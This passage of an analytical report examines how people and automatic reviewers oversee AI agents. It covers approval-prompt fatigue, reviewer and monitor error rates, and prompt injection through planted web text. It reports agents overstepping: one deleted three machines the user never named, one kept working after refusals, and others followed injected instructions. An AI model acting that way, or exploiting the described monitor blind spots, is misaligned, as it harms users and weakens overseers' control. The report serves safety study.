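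Overseers also looked mainly at what the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Overseers said they had not noticed any manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they had done the task themselves.

They therefore avoided more manipulation while noticing less of it. Besides Operator's own caution, Tang and colleagues credit people's conservative habit of stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The habit is sensible, but every site in the experiment contained a manipulative design, so stopping early almost always counted as a success. The experiment can't show how often the same people would have stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

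Overseers paid more attention when the agent asked them an explicit question than when they watched it work. They almost always examined its action when it asked them to confirm something, such as an order. This supports prompts before consequential actions, although people may examine an action and still misjudge it.

Each percentage for a single design comes from only about 11 people, so the drop from 40% to 25% on forced registration amounts to one person. The participants used fictional personal details, and a recording can't show whether they would have kept watching a real agent for ten minutes.

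### Confident and wrong

Browser agents often make mistakes without being manipulated, and users miss many of those too. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used the browser agent Magentic-UI. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six users noticed. In another task, a user believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping cart that held two.

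The researchers then tried three ways of summarising an agent's work. People identified between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers. They did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and several accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable. The best design listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. In a third study, an interface based on that design helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original interface. Each of these studies had only twelve participants. For the hotel errand, the results suggest that the browser should show assumptions, such as "price excludes tax", before the list of sites it compared.

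Programmers' confidence was just as poor a guide to whether they had caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the automatic checks. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence four or five out of five. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks they got right and about 6 on those they got wrong.

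These participants did better than Anthropic's testers, but their task was easier in some ways. They reviewed finished work, could run tests, and knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program. Users usually spend seconds on an approval prompt, not minutes.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether people are more careful after a visible failure. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The study had few tasks and few participants, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty. If the pattern holds, a user who catches her browser booking the wrong weekend may read the next prompt closely but read later ones less carefully.

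The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half. Practice could explain some of that rise, but if browser makers ever test users with faulty requests, the result is a reason to tell users what they missed.

### Attacks on browser users

No known experiment measures how often real users of an agentic browser detect an attack when the browser asks for approval. The closest studies, by Tang and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involved real people and a browser agent but no attacks.

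Irshad and colleagues attacked a working agentic browser, but with a simulated user. The simulated user refused every action that the new confirmation prompt marked as elevated risk, and no attack succeeded. The researchers acknowledge that a real user who is distracted or used to the prompts would do worse, and they call for a study with people to measure the actual rate.

Results from other kinds of agents don't support the assumption that users are diligent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with simulated assistants, including ones for email and web search, that an attacker had compromised. Fewer than one person in ten noticed anything unusual after a single warning at the start. About a quarter did when an alert interrupted the task because the output looked suspicious. These figures are rough because the paper gives inconsistent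 group sizes. They also don't measure refusal, since participants were asked afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Still, many people dismissed an alert about a real attack and carried on.

Anthropic's method would be fairly easy to apply to a browser, since it resembles the test with planted faulty proposals that *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests. A browser maker would have to report mistakes and attacks separately, and also count the harmless requests that users refuse. Without that count, it couldn't tell a very cautious user from a very perceptive one.

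## What users do with prompts in real use

Usage records show how people respond to prompts in their own work, when their own files are at stake. They can't show how often people refuse dangerous requests, as experiments with planted requests can, because nobody has marked which of the real requests were dangerous. The most detailed records come from Claude Code, and Anthropic published many of them while arguing for automatic review.

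### Approving 97% of requests

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. If the company counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a user who never reads would approve 100%. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 requests, which could include all 10 of the bad ones or none. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Its experiment in which paid testers approved 86% of dangerous commands is better evidence for that.

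Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. Users see a plan before the agent has done much work, when it is easy to send back, and they probably have an opinion on what it proposes. A permission prompt covers a single command in the middle of a job, and refusing it delays the job.

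A user who rejects a plan may have spotted a danger or may just prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report why people reject plans. People may also see plans mostly for work they already consider important.

A user who pushes back on an agent's plan can still overlook choices within it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts were probably deferring to the agent and not just recognising the better option. On the hotel errand, a user might send back a plan that omits her price limit, yet accept the agent's decision to rank hotels by their reviews, one of which an attacker planted.

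### Turning the prompts off

The approval rate covers only the prompts people see, and many Claude Code users have chosen settings that show them fewer. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 62% includes both people who once silenced prompts for a harmless command and people who never see a prompt.

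Other users have given up most of the protection without leaving manual mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

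These users still get prompts about other things, so they may well believe they are reviewing the agent's work. A browser user can make the same mistake when she chooses "always allow" for a site. If the site is her mailbox, that one choice might let the agent send mail as well as search it.

People also use automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

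Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, automatic approval doesn't always mean neglect. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The strategy also relies on users noticing problems in time, which is riskier in a browser than in code that a programmer can restore.

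### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in manual and automatic sessions. It started with sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

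Harmful actions of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. That could reverse the result. In the following example, only the two percentages are real:

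| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has a lower percentage of harmful sessions but a larger number of them. The pipeline could plausibly flag auto mode sessions more often, since Claude works for longer stretches in that mode and takes more actions that might trigger a flag. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode instead, 24 would be harmful in auto mode and 63 in manual approval.

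Users also chose their own mode, which may bias the comparison between manual approval and auto mode. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions include more work in which a mistake can do serious damage, and this makes manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode could also look worse than it is if people use it for long unattended jobs where more can go wrong.

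Anthropic doesn't say how often the grading model agreed with human graders, so the results are somewhat uncertain. If the model classifies harm much as the automatic reviewer does, it will tend to miss the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

Regardless of how reliable the comparison is, manual approval didn't prevent all serious harm. But many users had broad allow-rules, so some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt.

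Anthropic's claim about productivity has similar problems. The company writes that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, the people using it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review). The post doesn't explain how Anthropic made the comparison. The keenest users may have switched first, and they might have produced more in any mode. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality.

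### What practitioners say about their own attention

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers:

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
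| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

Real attention is probably lower than these answers suggest. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, although fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Most respondents (73%) also claimed to understand their agents fully. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly, and their volunteers may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most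 people.

The answers suggest that people save their attention for requests that look risky or out of place. This helps them catch an agent that wants to delete a folder for no apparent reason, but it is poorly suited to catching an attack that looks like part of the job. For example, a request to fill in the "special requests" box on a hotel form is neither unexpected nor obviously destructive, even if the text being entered is the whole loyalty email.

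Interviewees gave ordinary reasons for not reading prompts. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the goal of working faster. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and just test the result. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a series of similar requests.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since users may only be tired or facing a deadline. A browser that learns from its users when to prompt them could easily make that mistake.

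Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent from doing what the user objected to. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. After a refusal, agents often look for another way to do the task, which is often useful. If a user won't let the agent open her mailbox to find her hotel loyalty number, it might find the number on the travel site instead. But if she refused because she didn't want to share the number at all, the agent has ignored what she meant. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

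Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

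Better-designed prompts might help, since Akhawe and Felt found that design strongly affects how people respond to browser security warnings. But those warnings are typically about a problem with a page, while an agent's prompts are about steps towards a goal the user has set, and most of the time nothing is wrong.

### Reports of damaged files

Some review failures become public because someone loses data. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness that hadn't yet led to either. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels.

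Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31, users were asked to approve an action without enough information to judge it. Six reports fall into both groups. Automatic approval was therefore much more common than uninformative prompts, but users may have switched prompts off because they were frequent and hard to understand.

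The 105 reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because a user who refuses a bad command has nothing to report. The collection therefore leaves out the cases where prompts worked. Most reports also involved other causes. The model's errors contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software around it to 218, so better review wouldn't necessarily have prevented the damage in all 105.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of an uninformative request to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A browser prompt that asks whether the agent may click "Continue" has the same weakness, because the effect of the click depends on the website. It might open another page of the form or complete a booking.

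Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the reports made the timing clear, but noticing often didn't help. Some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether it could be recovered.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed their actual effects. They tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as deleting source files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage on its own in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the damage, but the user could still discard the changes. A browser can similarly hold an email draft or a half-filled form for review, but it can't hold back a payment that a hotel has already received.

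### How much useful work browser agents do

People have less reason to put up with prompts if the agent doesn't finish the job, and early reviews of agentic browsers were discouraging. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Failing Badly*, Landymore recounts tests from December 2025 by Victoria Song of The Verge. When Song asked several browsers to find emails that needed a reply, she had to write a long and very specific request before Comet and Dia flagged a few relevant ones. Other browsers picked out spam. The browsers researched running shoes quickly but sometimes recommended the wrong colour.

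Song also tried to buy something with Atlas. It repeatedly asked her whether the right item was in the cart, and once spent a full minute trying to close a window. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) similarly reports occasional bugs and failures on requests that seemed simple during a month of testing.

Other testers got more done. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, the reviewer asked Claude to organise nearly 900 loose files in his Google Drive. It sorted them into six main folders, dealt with almost 50 duplicates, and set aside files it wasn't sure about. It also learned to collect his balances from several reward programmes, with only a couple of password errors.

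The reviewer didn't even supervise the password entries. He noted that he might not know Claude had logged him into an account, because he wasn't watching the whole time. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. Their answers were about coding agents, and he is only one user, but his review shows how quickly someone can grant such access once the agent does something useful with it.

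More systematic tests still find many failures. *WebFovea* (2026) reports human-verified results from WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. Anthropic's computer-use agent succeeded 16% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better.

Results are worse on longer tasks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested agents, including Atlas and Comet, on finding information and then organising and displaying it. For most of them, full success was close to zero and partial success was low. The commercial browsers still had a clear advantage on complicated live pages and with pop-up advertisements.

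*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026), from the software vendor Decodo, covers a much wider range of products. It scores 45 tools on ten capabilities, mainly from their documentation. Decodo also tried some of them. Despite its claimed full marks for multi-step tasks, the browser Fellou got stuck on complex layouts and sometimes looped, while the coding agent Devin finished two of ten tasks. Hale (2026) covered the report for a wider audience in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*.

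Kazlauskas reports that 18 of the 35 tools that fully document multi-step tasks document no confirmation step before an irreversible action. Those tools may still require confirmation, so the figure is better evidence of how little vendors tell users than of how their agents behave. Kazlauskas also counts ten tools that do document such a step but names only nine. Gemini in Chrome isn't among the nine, even though Google's agent stops before it buys or posts anything.

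An agent can also do something wrong while completing a task. ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, though not specifically in a browser. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays TechCrunch's account of the results. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. Even among attempts that generally produced the right result, about 10% broke a safety requirement, so a user who checks only whether the task got done would miss some of these problems.

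### Friction from prompts and from failure

None of these tests separates the time users lose to safety prompts from the time they lose to agents that get stuck. A rough estimate for the hotel errand could assume that the user needs ten minutes to book the room herself if the agent fails, and that she spends about 16 seconds on each prompt, the median for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. This ignores the time she spends discovering that the agent has failed.

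| How often the browser asks | Time spent on prompts | Expected time lost to failure, 47% success | Expected time lost to failure, 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice, before entering personal data and before booking | About 30 seconds | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Before each of 30 actions | About 8 minutes | 5 minutes 18 seconds | 30 seconds |

With an agent that succeeds 47% of the time, this user loses about ten times as much time to failures as to two well-placed prompts, so removing those prompts would hardly make the browser more convenient. If the browser asks at every step, the prompts take more time than the failures. Prompts also account for a larger share of the lost time as agents improve. At 95% success, even two prompts take about as long as the failures.

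Programmers may complain so much about prompts partly because their agents can do long stretches of useful work, and manual approval keeps interrupting it. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

The number of prompts depends heavily on the software, even when the work is the same. Zhong and colleagues gave several coding agents 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. They chose "don't ask again" whenever they could, so these are low estimates of how often each tool would ask:

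| Tool | Tasks completed | Average prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asked for permission most often and completed the fewest tasks. Its rules blocked access to files outside the project folder, but the agent kept trying to reach them, which added prompts and did not finish the job. Codex asked less often because it ran inside a sandbox and needed permission only to leave it.

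The two kinds of friction can therefore have the same cause. Atlas may have asked repeatedly about the shopping cart as a safety check, or because it had lost track of what it had already put there. Either way, Song had to answer. A browser maker that wants to interrupt people less could start by reducing questions like these. An agent that read the cart correctly would need to ask only once, just before paying.

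## How reliably software decides which actions need a human

A browser that asks the user only once, just before a payment, has to recognise which click will make the payment. Any design that doesn't ask about every action relies on software to make decisions like this. Either the agent judges that its next action is consequential and stops to ask, or a separate reviewer judges each action the agent proposes. OpenAI has published scores for the first method since January 2025, and Anthropic has published error rates for the second.

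### When the agent decides to ask

The system prompt for Operator, OpenAI's early browser agent, required it to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion, an appointment or a message. It was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. Willison quotes this rule in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, from a copy that Johann Rehberger obtained. On the hotel errand, the agent would have to ask before clicking the booking button, but probably not before typing the loyalty number into the form.

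Without safeguards, the model behind OpenAI's Operator made 13 troublesome errors on 100 typical prompts, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a reminder to take medicine on the wrong date. In a test of 607 tasks with safeguards in place, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it.

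OpenAI also says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it got that figure. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, a 90% reduction requires the user to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers shown a conventional prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests. At that rate, the reduction would be about 41%.

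Later models have scored about the same:

| Model | Asked when it should have, overall | Before financial transactions | Before high-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator on the o3 model, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
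| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI (2025) reported 94% for the second Operator, but two months later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported 92.1% for the same model and 90.8% for the first Operator. According to that card, its test understated the true rate because many recorded failures were errors in the test. OpenAI introduced an improved test with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and reported results under the same three headings in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

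At 98% for payments, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail to ask before one payment in 50. The 2026 cards don't give the number of test cases, so the drop from 100% may be noise.

None of these scores falls when an agent asks unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. Unnecessary questions are still a problem for users. OpenAI tells developers that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is more likely to ask when an answer could materially change the result, and may therefore stop when the user expected it to continue.

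The scores also depend on which actions OpenAI thinks the agent should ask the user about. OpenAI manually tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks where it might accidentally share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an agent that failed 31% of such tasks would still pass eight in a row about one time in 20.

Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has put the rule for when to ask a human in the model's instructions instead of training a single rule into the model. OpenAI can now update the rule quickly, and developers can write their own, alongside a policy for high-risk actions that OpenAI sets for everyone. A company that builds a browser on one of these models might choose a looser rule, and then OpenAI's scores wouldn't apply to its browser.

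### When the agent doesn't see the risk

An agent that has misunderstood its task relies on the same misunderstanding when deciding whether to ask a human. In one internal example from OpenAI, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines, identified by name. It couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. The agent seems to have treated the substitution as part of what the user had approved. OpenAI found that this model went beyond the user's intent in coding tests more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates were low.

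Attacks can exploit the same weakness. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted text that looked like help with the user's task. Agents identified the kind of site they were reading, such as a travel blog, but didn't detect when the next step was unrelated to the task. An agent that mistakes a risky step for a routine one has no reason to ask a human about it.

In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Operator sometimes carried out the attacker's instructions without asking for confirmation, such as by posting a comment in the user's name. They acknowledge that Operator's safeguards made complex or high-risk actions much harder to trigger. But Operator was less likely to ask for confirmation when the user had said she was stepping away and leaving the task to it. People naturally write this when they delegate a task, and it weakens the safeguard when nobody is watching.

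Newer agents are probably harder to mislead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing tests. But if an agent accepts the planted review's claim that the hotel needs the whole loyalty email, it will treat pasting the email as ordinary form-filling. A 93% score on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that the agent would ask a human first.

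### How a separate reviewer works

Shapira and colleagues suggest giving the decision to a second model that receives only the user's task and the proposed action. Because this model never reads the page, text planted there can't influence it directly. They warn that it might lose this protection if it also read the agent's reasoning, which could repeat what the page said.

Anthropic built its reviewer for Claude Code on a similar principle. An action goes through these stages:

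1. Before the agent reads a web page, file or other outside text, a separate probe scans it for prompt injection. If the text looks suspicious, the probe adds a warning, and the agent still receives the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let some kinds through without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder.
3. For everything else, a model makes a fast check and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
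4. If the fast check blocks the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the slower check also blocks the action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The fixed rules include permissions the user has granted, but auto mode ignores the broadest of these permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer. The fixed rules would probably save the reviewer less work in a browser, where even opening a page can disclose data. Claude Code already sends web requests to the reviewer.

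The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer is supposed to block this because the job could belong to someone else. A browser agent could make the same mistake if a user with two hotel bookings asked it to cancel "my booking".

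To make this comparison, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into approving something, but the reviewer also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel booking 4471, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found that number in the user's mailbox or made it up.

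Anthropic varied how much information the reviewer received. The reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's explanations and the outside text. With only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Google's reviewer for Chrome doesn't receive raw web content. Microsoft's design for Edge involves the user sooner. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes a second model that checks whether the agent is drifting from its task and asks the user about sites that seem unrelated. Edge also asks before the agent continues in sensitive settings such as email or banking.

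A false alarm in Edge therefore interrupts the user, while one in Claude Code usually makes the agent try again. OpenAI's checks for GPT-6 Astra can be more disruptive. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI warns that they will sometimes slow, pause or end harmless work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user reviews the flagged action before the agent continues, but for developers using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

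### Anthropic's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how often its reviewer was wrong on three sets of actions:

| | False alarm rate, 10,000 real actions | Miss rate, 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms. It also approves some dangerous actions that the fast check had blocked, which roughly triples the miss rate in both sets. Anthropic accepts the extra misses in exchange for fewer unnecessary blocks.

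The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to an agent's own mistakes, because it comes from dangerous actions Claude attempted in real sessions. It is also the least certain, with about nine misses in 52 cases and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is much more precise, at about 40 actions in 10,000 with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

Even that wide interval covers only chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may miss those more often. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast check and to choose what information the reviewer receives, so the result is probably better than it would be on new cases.

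In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. A browser reviewer could similarly treat "book the cheapest room under $200" as consent to a non-refundable rate.

All three sets came from coding. A shell command usually shows at least part of what it will do, but a click on "Continue" shows almost nothing without the surrounding page. A browser's reviewer that can't read the page depends on an accurate description of the click. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in Claude in Chrome, but its published error rates are for Claude Code.

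OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, had a monitor that checked the screen for prompt injection and paused the agent if it found any. According to older figures from OpenAI, the monitor caught 76 of 77 injection attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. At that rate, a hotel task with 30 screens would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one unnecessary pause.

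The monitor's 99% catch rate may not hold for new attacks. OpenAI says the rate was 79% until testers discovered new attacks and the company updated the monitor within a day. This shows that OpenAI could respond quickly to a known attack, but also that the monitor could miss many attacks before it was updated.

### Newer results

Anthropic's reviewer has probably improved since March. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the August experiment with paid testers. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

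On the Apollo attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This suggests that Anthropic didn't just teach the reviewer to recognise particular examples. But Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. It also published no new false alarm rate, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more harmless actions.

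Anthropic has also told the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, so the reviewer doesn't have to make the difficult judgment of whether she has consented. The rule would be harder to apply in a browser, because booking a hotel, for example, requires sending personal data to an outside company.

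The evidence from Anthropic's customers is less convincing. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block if each had just 26 actions, all harmless.

OpenAI's reviewer may add less as agents improve. In an OpenAI test of computer use, reported by the developer site Tenten, the reviewer reduced the rate of unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (a drop of about 80%), but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra (a drop of 25%). The errors that remain in a better agent may also be hard for a reviewer to detect. These figures are second-hand, and a change from 2.4% to 1.8% could involve very few cases.

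### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At Anthropic's March error rates, the reviewer would let through about 1.7 of the 10 and block about 40 harmless actions, so about one block in six would stop a dangerous action.

If the software asked a person about all 10,000 actions and she refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the paid testers did, about 8.6 dangerous actions would go ahead. At 16 seconds per prompt, she would spend about 44 hours answering.

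The table adds a person and an agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval. It assumes that the person refuses 76% of dangerous actions, the best result in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and that the agent asks before 93% of dangerous actions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's general test.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions that go ahead, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked or asked about |
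|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | 1.7 | About 40 |
| Person asked about everything, refuses 13.6% | 8.6 | 9,990 |
| Person asked about everything, refuses 76% | 2.4 | 9,990 |
| Agent asks, person refuses 13.6% | 8.7 | Unknown |
| Agent asks, person refuses 76% | 2.9 | Unknown |

These rates come from tests that used different actions and definitions of danger, so the table is illustrative and does not rank the results. The reviewer's 1.7 could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3 because of the small sample alone. OpenAI's 93% also covers actions the agent should ask about, most of which are presumably not dangerous. If the agent has been misled, it might ask far less often.

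The table still shows that improving the person's judgment would help much more than making the agent ask more reliably. If the person refuses only 13.6% of dangerous actions, an agent that never failed to ask would reduce the number going ahead only from 8.7 to 8.6. A person who refused 76% would come close to the automatic reviewer, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and nobody could keep up that level of attention for 10,000.

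### Keeping a person on high-stakes actions

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and that its reviewer shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. It gave similar advice in August, when it made auto mode the default.

Anthropic's own experiment casts some doubt on this advice, because the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed. If people always did that badly, asking them as well would hardly help. But those testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic's advice concerns careful review, which is easier when people check only a few important actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and one in 100 is high-stakes, asking only about those means the user answers 100 prompts instead of 10,000.

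The reviewer's typical mistake is another reason to ask the user. When the reviewer misses something, it has usually recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user agreed to it. The user is the best judge of that. If the browser shows her that the room is non-refundable, she knows whether she meant to accept that when she asked for the cheapest room.

The automated reviewer can still check a high-stakes action before the user sees it, so she doesn't have to catch every problem herself. But its approval shouldn't replace hers, and the browser shouldn't depend on the agent to recognise when to ask her. For payments, ordinary software can require her approval every time, as ChatGPT Wallet does at launch. Disclosures are harder to cover with a fixed rule, because the same text box can hold a request for a quiet room or the whole loyalty email.

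## Attack tests and reported incidents

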